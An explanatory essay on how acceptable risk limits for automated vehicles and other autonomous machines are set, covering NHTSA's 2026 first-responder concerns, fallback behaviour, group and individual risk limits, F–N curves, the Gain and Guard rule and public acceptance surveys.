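A stopped car can still harm people, for example by blocking an ambulance. On 8 July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency pointed out that human drivers who get in the way can face fines and even jail.

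Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the letter called this a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 uses the same term for a hazard that arises without any fault. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may be carrying out its fallback exactly as designed. Its designers judged the stop by the risk of a collision, which is low for a stationary car.

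NHTSA called the developers to meetings by the end of July to present solutions. It reserved its enforcement powers, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted that the agency specified no penalties. Later that month, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to a Streetsblog USA opinion piece. The piece argues that these standards should also test how a car responds when a police officer's signals contradict the traffic lights, and define what a remote helper may authorise.

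NHTSA's announcement didn't include a count of the incidents, so nobody can yet say how much harm they add per mile. Crash statistics won't show it, however good the comparison with human drivers, because if a patient dies after a robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes, the death doesn't appear in the robotaxi's record.

### Leaving the stopped state

EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only once the car's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found nothing in the rules about what to do if the cause remains. In Germany, a remote operator is supposed to check the manoeuvres the car proposes and choose one, or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, someone at the scene has to drive it away.

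The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place. Limping can make things worse. The connection may drop halfway, the damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expected the car to stay still may be confused when it moves.

With the invented figures used earlier, a car stopped in the lane adds a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per minute, and one stopped on the shoulder adds a tenth of that. If driving slowly to the shoulder carries a one-off risk of 10⁻⁴, the car should move only if help is more than about 14 minutes away. An operator who has just connected to the car knows none of these numbers, has to judge the scene through sensors that may have caused the stop, and may have been idle a minute before.

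To see what such an operator faces, Kröger and Brettin took five of their reasons for stopping, such as a failed power supply, and worked through the possible sequences of events with up to eight experts. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. Many sequences ended with the car back in traffic for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. These possible outcomes came from brainstorming, without probabilities, so they don't show how often each would occur.

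Sometimes every option may carry an unacceptable risk. One proposed response is to shrink the operational design domain, so that a car doesn't drive on a road where it would have nowhere acceptable to stop, even if it can drive there well. This would be a strong safeguard but also a severe restriction, since it could exclude long tunnels, narrow bridges and motorways without a hard shoulder.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

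Aircraft designers have no stopped state to rely on until the aircraft is on the ground, so they have to keep it flying. A twin-engine airliner can continue on one engine, and its operator needs approval for routes far from an airport. For routes up to three hours from a diversion airport, US guidance sets a target of about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If failures are independent, the chance of losing one engine in a given hour and the other during a three-hour diversion is

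*(2 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹*

This is close to aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, and most flights spend little time that far out. The calculation leaves out shared causes such as contaminated fuel. It works as well as it does because airlines can measure the shutdown rate over many millions of engine-hours, and no developer has that much operating data for a new learned controller.

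Light aircraft can now fall back to an automatic landing. Garmin's Autoland, which US authorities first certified in 2020, picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 in Colorado, after a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave Autoland in control. One success shows that the fallback can work outside tests, but provides little evidence about its failure rate.

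Safety engineers traditionally make an industrial machine safe by cutting its power, either at once or after a controlled stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and can injure people nearby. The top of a rigid pole 1.75 m tall hits the ground at about 7 m/s when it tips over. A robot crumples as it falls, so the pole gives only a rough estimate of its speed, but contact limits allow a robot with a moving mass of 10 kg to hit a person's chest at only about 0.6 m/s. Designers can have the robot sit or kneel before the power goes off, which requires its balance controller to keep working during the emergency. They can also keep people out of falling range, as fences do around industrial robots. An ISO working group's standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in 2025. Public data on injuries from such falls are too scarce to show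 how well either measure works.

An automated insulin pump can't stop for long either. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours, so the pump reverts to preset hourly doses if the sensor signal disappears. After 20 minutes without a signal, the Omnipod 5, for example, gives the preset dose or the dose its algorithm had recently been using, whichever is lower, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness sooner than too little can cause serious illness.

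This fallback is unusually well understood because ordinary pumps worked this way before automation. While it is active, the patient faces roughly the same risk as with the older device, provided the preset doses are up to date. In the main trial of the first such system on the US market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, 124 people used it for a total of 12,389 days without a case of severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, the illness that follows from too little insulin. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a rate of up to one serious event per patient every 11 years. The trial covered automatic and preset dosing together, so it doesn't give a separate rate for the fallback.

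## Who bears the risk, and who decides

A person who wears an automated insulin pump bears nearly all of its risk and gets nearly all of its benefit. With a robotaxi, the passenger gets a ride and the company gets a fare, but pedestrians bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. A robotaxi fleet could meet a limit on total injuries regardless of how those injuries were divided between passengers and pedestrians.

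### Fewer injuries, but more injured pedestrians

In a hypothetical city, crashes injure 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians a year. After robotaxis replace all human drivers, crashes injure 340 occupants and 260 pedestrians a year. Total injuries fall by 40 per cent, but pedestrian injuries rise by 30 per cent. This could happen if the software is excellent at avoiding other cars but often fails to detect people in dark clothing.

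If the city has a limit of 700 injuries a year, the robotaxis meet it. They break a limit only if pedestrians have a separate one. The robotaxis also pass under positive risk balance, because Werling and colleagues' three inequalities separate injuries by severity and not by victim. Supporters of safety envelopes would ask whether each car stayed inside its envelope. If the extra pedestrians stepped out too close for any car to stop, the cars were not at fault. If the detector missed them, an assumption failed. Neither judgment depends on whether the yearly figure is 200 or 260. Koopman and Widen would want the safety case to claim that no group is worse off. A safety case with that claim fails, but a developer who leaves it out can pass.

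Who gets hurt can change even when total harm falls in every group. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites the law professor Matthew Wansley, who expects automated vehicles to make errors that human drivers would not. Some of the people they injure would therefore have been unharmed under human driving, even if the vehicles spare a larger number whom human drivers would have injured.

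Waymo's record doesn't show risk shifting from one main group of road users to another. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. By the company's own count, they also had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists, over their first 56.7 million driverless miles, a figure the UK government repeats in its consultation. Smaller groups are harder to check. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight published pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children markedly more often than adults. These were research models that used only camera images, so the result doesn't show that robotaxis miss children more often, but it is a good reason to test whether they do.

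### Limits for groups and for individuals

The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each group or operating condition. Britain's draft safety principles are a partial step towards this, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It is unclear whether a 30 per cent rise in injured pedestrians would be disproportionate if total injuries fell by 40 per cent. Several organisations that answered the UK government's call for evidence wanted incident data split by type of road user, which a regulator would need for any limit specific to a group.

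A second remedy limits the risk to any one person. Suppose each crossing in front of a robotaxi carries a 1 in 100 million chance of death. A resident who crosses once a day has a yearly risk of about 1 in 270,000. A street trader beside the depot, who crosses 100 times a day on 300 days a year, has a yearly risk of 1 in 3,300. Britain's HSE calls a yearly risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and the trader's risk is three times that. One trader adds almost nothing to the city's total risk, so only a limit on individual risk would catch the problem.

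An individual limit alone isn't enough either. If a machine exposes each of 300 million people to a yearly risk of one in a million, nobody's risk is high, but about 300 people die every year. Regulators of hazardous industries therefore often use both kinds of limit.

### Many deaths from one cause

A third kind of limit concerns events that kill many people at once. Engineers plot a frequency–severity curve, usually called an F–N curve, which shows how often per year they expect an event with *N* or more deaths. The curve has to stay below a line of the form

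*F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ*

where *C* sets how strict the limit is and *a* sets how much stricter it gets for larger disasters. With *a* = 1, an event that kills 100 people may happen a hundredth as often as one that kills a single person. With *a* = 2, it may happen only a ten-thousandth as often. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants uses *a* = 2, and allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more once in 10 million years. HSE has a single point instead of a line. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

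Such curves mattered little for cars while people drove them, because one driver's mistake doesn't make drivers in other cities repeat it. Identical software, however, can fail the same way everywhere. One worry in the British call for evidence was that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be "consistently wrong" in certain situations.

Suppose two fleets each cause an average of one death a year. In the first, the deaths are independent, and the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in nine million. In the second, a software flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 100 people before anyone can stop the cars. A limit on average deaths does not distinguish between the fleets. Under an F–N line with *C* = 2 deaths a year, whether the second fleet passes depends on *a*. If *a* = 1, the line permits such a disaster once in 50 years, so the fleet passes. If *a*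 = 2, the line permits it once in 5,000 years, and the fleet's risk is 50 times the limit.

People disagree about whether the steeper line is right. The argument for it is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in a technology that saves lives on balance. The argument against it is that a hundred deaths are just as bad when they happen separately, and money spent on preventing a rare disaster cannot be spent on preventing a larger number of single deaths.

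F–N curves also need adapting to software, because they were designed for explosions and floods. If a software flaw kills 100 people in 100 separate crashes over a weekend, a regulator who counts by crash records 100 events with one death each, and the steep line's stricter limit on events with many deaths never applies. The regulator would have to count all deaths from the same flaw as one event. The death toll depends partly on how quickly the company can stop the fleet, and sending an update to 1 per cent of cars first puts far fewer people at risk. Stopping every car at once has its own dangers, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

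### The Gain and Guard rule

Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation founded by people whose loved ones were killed or seriously injured in traffic, published a proposal in June 2026 that combines a limit on the average with a limit for each operating condition. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain and Guard rule. Before full-scale commercial deployment, automated vehicles would have to

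- cut fatality, injury and crash rates at least tenfold compared with human drivers, averaged over all the domains in which they may operate and weighted by how much they drive in each (Gain);
- not increase those rates in any single domain (Guard).

Regulators would control five stages of certification, from simulation to full deployment. The organisation's policy counsel, Marco Conner, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that the tenfold safety minimum should later rise towards a hundredfold, because commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile.

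Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) reviews the rule. Andrew Miller, who wrote it, discloses that he contributed to the framework. He supports the tenfold floor partly because he thinks Waymo has already reached it, but the figures he cites don't support this if the rule is read literally. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes makes it between five and six times safer. The 94 per cent reduction he cites for serious-injury crashes makes them about 17 times rarer, but even Waymo's later figures include only three such crashes, so the true factor could be below seven. For crashes worth reporting to the police, the IIHS result is a factor of just over three. The safest operator with a public record would therefore fail the Gain half, and it has driven too few miles to support any conclusion about deaths.

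Delay does more harm than Miller allows. At the rates reported earlier, each million miles that Waymo takes over from human drivers prevents about 3.1 injury crashes. Making the system ten times safer would prevent only 0.3 more per million miles. Keeping the fleet off the road for a year to make that improvement would therefore allow as many injury crashes as the improvement would prevent in more than ten years of the same mileage.

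RAND's estimate of the harm from waiting also supports this objection. The framework addresses it by allowing weaker systems to operate in supervised stages, with example thresholds of two and four times safer than human drivers. How many extra injuries the rule causes then depends on how large a supervised fleet may grow. If the limit is a few hundred cars, the rule leads to nearly as many extra injuries as a ban. If it is tens of thousands, the tenfold floor mostly determines when supervision ends, and companies still have a reason to improve. The stages also let new competitors enter the market, which matters if only one company is near the floor.

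The problem with the Guard half is that it changes the result only in domains with less than a tenth of the expected crashes, and those domains have the least data. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over a fleet's mileage, 15 of them in snow. The Gain half allows the fleet ten crashes in total. A fleet that is worse than human drivers in snow would have more than 15 crashes there, so it would fail the Gain half anyway.

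Engineers need about 220 million miles without a death in one domain to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate there is below the US average. If the domain makes up 5 per cent of the fleet's driving, the whole fleet has to drive about 4.4 billion miles. For injury crashes, with Waymo's human benchmark, 800,000 miles in the domain without one would be enough, or 16 million for the whole fleet. Changing Lanes therefore proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal behaviour such as passing a stopped school bus. But a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers in some domain and still kill people more often.

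Regulators also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Scarce data in a single domain blocks a company that must show it is no worse than people in every domain, but protects the company if the regulator must show that it is worse. Testing many domains also produces false alarms. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers in 20 domains has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Miller wants US states to agree in advance on a common list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each, which would also stop a company from hiding poor results in one district by counting it as part of a larger one.

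The Guard half protects places and conditions, not groups of people. The Gain half incidentally protects groups that suffer a large share of the injuries, by the same arithmetic as for snow. Pedestrians suffer a fifth of the injuries in the invented city, so a fleet that injured more of them could not reach a tenfold reduction. Wheelchair users suffer far less than a tenth, so their risk could double without the fleet failing either half. The framework covers them separately by requiring companies to show that their cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

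### What the public says it would accept

Researchers have tried to find the acceptable level of risk by asking people, and how they ask matters a good deal. In one survey of 499 people, some judged risks from self-driving cars and others judged risks from human-driven cars. The researchers varied the size of the risk, recorded how many people accepted it, and fitted a curve for each kind of car. The curves showed that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports the same multiple from studies in China and South Korea. When the researchers described both kinds of car as equally safe, participants still accepted less risk from the self-driving one. Lower trust explained the difference, rather than stronger negative feelings.

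A British survey used a stricter comparison, the careful and competent driver. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, describes how the research company DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024 whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
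|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

US polls mostly measure trust. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA surveyed a national sample of about 1,000 people about riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 per cent said they would trust it while 61 per cent said they would be afraid. AAA didn't specify a level of safety in the question, so the answers can't show what level would be enough. In another online survey, American drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than their own driving, which most of them believed was safer than average.

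The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Half of the groups were made up of drivers and half of non-drivers. Participants heard from an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed casualty figures. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. Part of that rise came from explaining the benchmark, as many participants accepted it only once a graph showed them that it was a higher standard than average driving. The sample wasn't representative, and participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their answers.

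Of the 80 responses to the call for evidence, 65 came from organisations, including nine from insurance and seven from vehicle makers or developers. Fifty of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. No disability group responded, although the principle would affect disabled people more than most.

In these studies, most people want machines to be clearly safer than human drivers. The studies don't yield a usable number, because a multiple such as "twice as safe" means little to someone who doesn't know how many casualties there are now. When DG Cities asked people to guess how many were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, the average answer was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Someone who gave the average answer and wants casualties halved presumably imagines about 5,700, but half the official figure is nearly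 15,000, which is more than that person thinks happen now.

The survey questions also tend to be about whether people would *use* the machine. A passenger who thinks a robotaxi is too dangerous can take the bus, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars come down the street. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises public engagement on self-driving vehicles for treating people as users rather than citizens. In a reply to the UK government, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) argued that if people stop walking or cycling because they fear automated vehicles, regulators should count that as harm. Fewer pedestrians would mean fewer pedestrian injuries, so this harm would appear as an improvement in the crash statistics.

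### Who sets the limit

| Who sets it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Under UN Regulation No. 185, it states what level of risk would be unreasonable | It profits from a loose limit |
| Standards body | ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press on a person | Its committees depend on industry experts and answer to no voters |
| Regulator | Aviation authorities chose 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition | It may lack the expertise to check, or be too close to the industry |
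| Court | A jury decides whether a company took reasonable care | It rules on one case, after the harm |
| Legislature | Britain's Parliament chose "careful and competent" | It usually chooses words and leaves others to interpret them |

Most real systems combine several of these. In Britain, Parliament wrote the standard into law, the transport secretary drafts the principles that interpret it, and Parliament must approve them before they take effect. Developers then supply much of the evidence that they meet the principles. The workshop participants thought government should set the benchmark and were wary of letting developers set or assess their own. When 84 of them chose the kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 picked independent certification or audits and 16 picked real-world outcomes such as injury data.

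A court can impose a limit on risk that nobody had written down. Under a classic test in American negligence law, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. This resembles HSE's rule, but without the extra weight on safety. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which its driver-assistance system was on, although the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The verdict gave other companies a strong reason for caution but didn't establish what failure rate would have been low enough.

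Families for Safe Streets wants a fund, paid for by the whole industry, to compensate victims up to a set amount without requiring them to prove fault. Those who profit from the cars would then bear some of the cost of a crash. Miller supports automatic payment but objects to a common fund, because the safest company could have to pay for the crashes of the most dangerous one. He would make each company insure itself, as airlines do.

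### Publishing the number or judging each case

The case for publishing a limit is strongest where the people at risk have no other say. Pedestrians can't negotiate with a robotaxi company, but if they know the limit, they or their representatives can dispute it and compare it with the injuries that follow. Levy and Perl want a public authority to publish the figure for this reason. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) also bases its proposed US federal safety framework on openness. Workshop participants said access to safety data would increase their trust even if they never looked at it.

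Those who prefer case-by-case judgement reply that one figure can't cover every situation, and that engineers may treat it as permission to stop improving the system. A total can also hide the transfer of risk in the invented city unless it is published with separate figures for pedestrians.

Companies also have a reason to avoid putting a number on acceptable risk, because a manufacturer that calculates its residual risk honestly may fare worse in court than one that never does. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of a car maker that had left out a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more heavily if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. If a regulator or legislature sets the risk limit, the manufacturer no longer has to defend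 the number, only its evidence that the machine stays below it.
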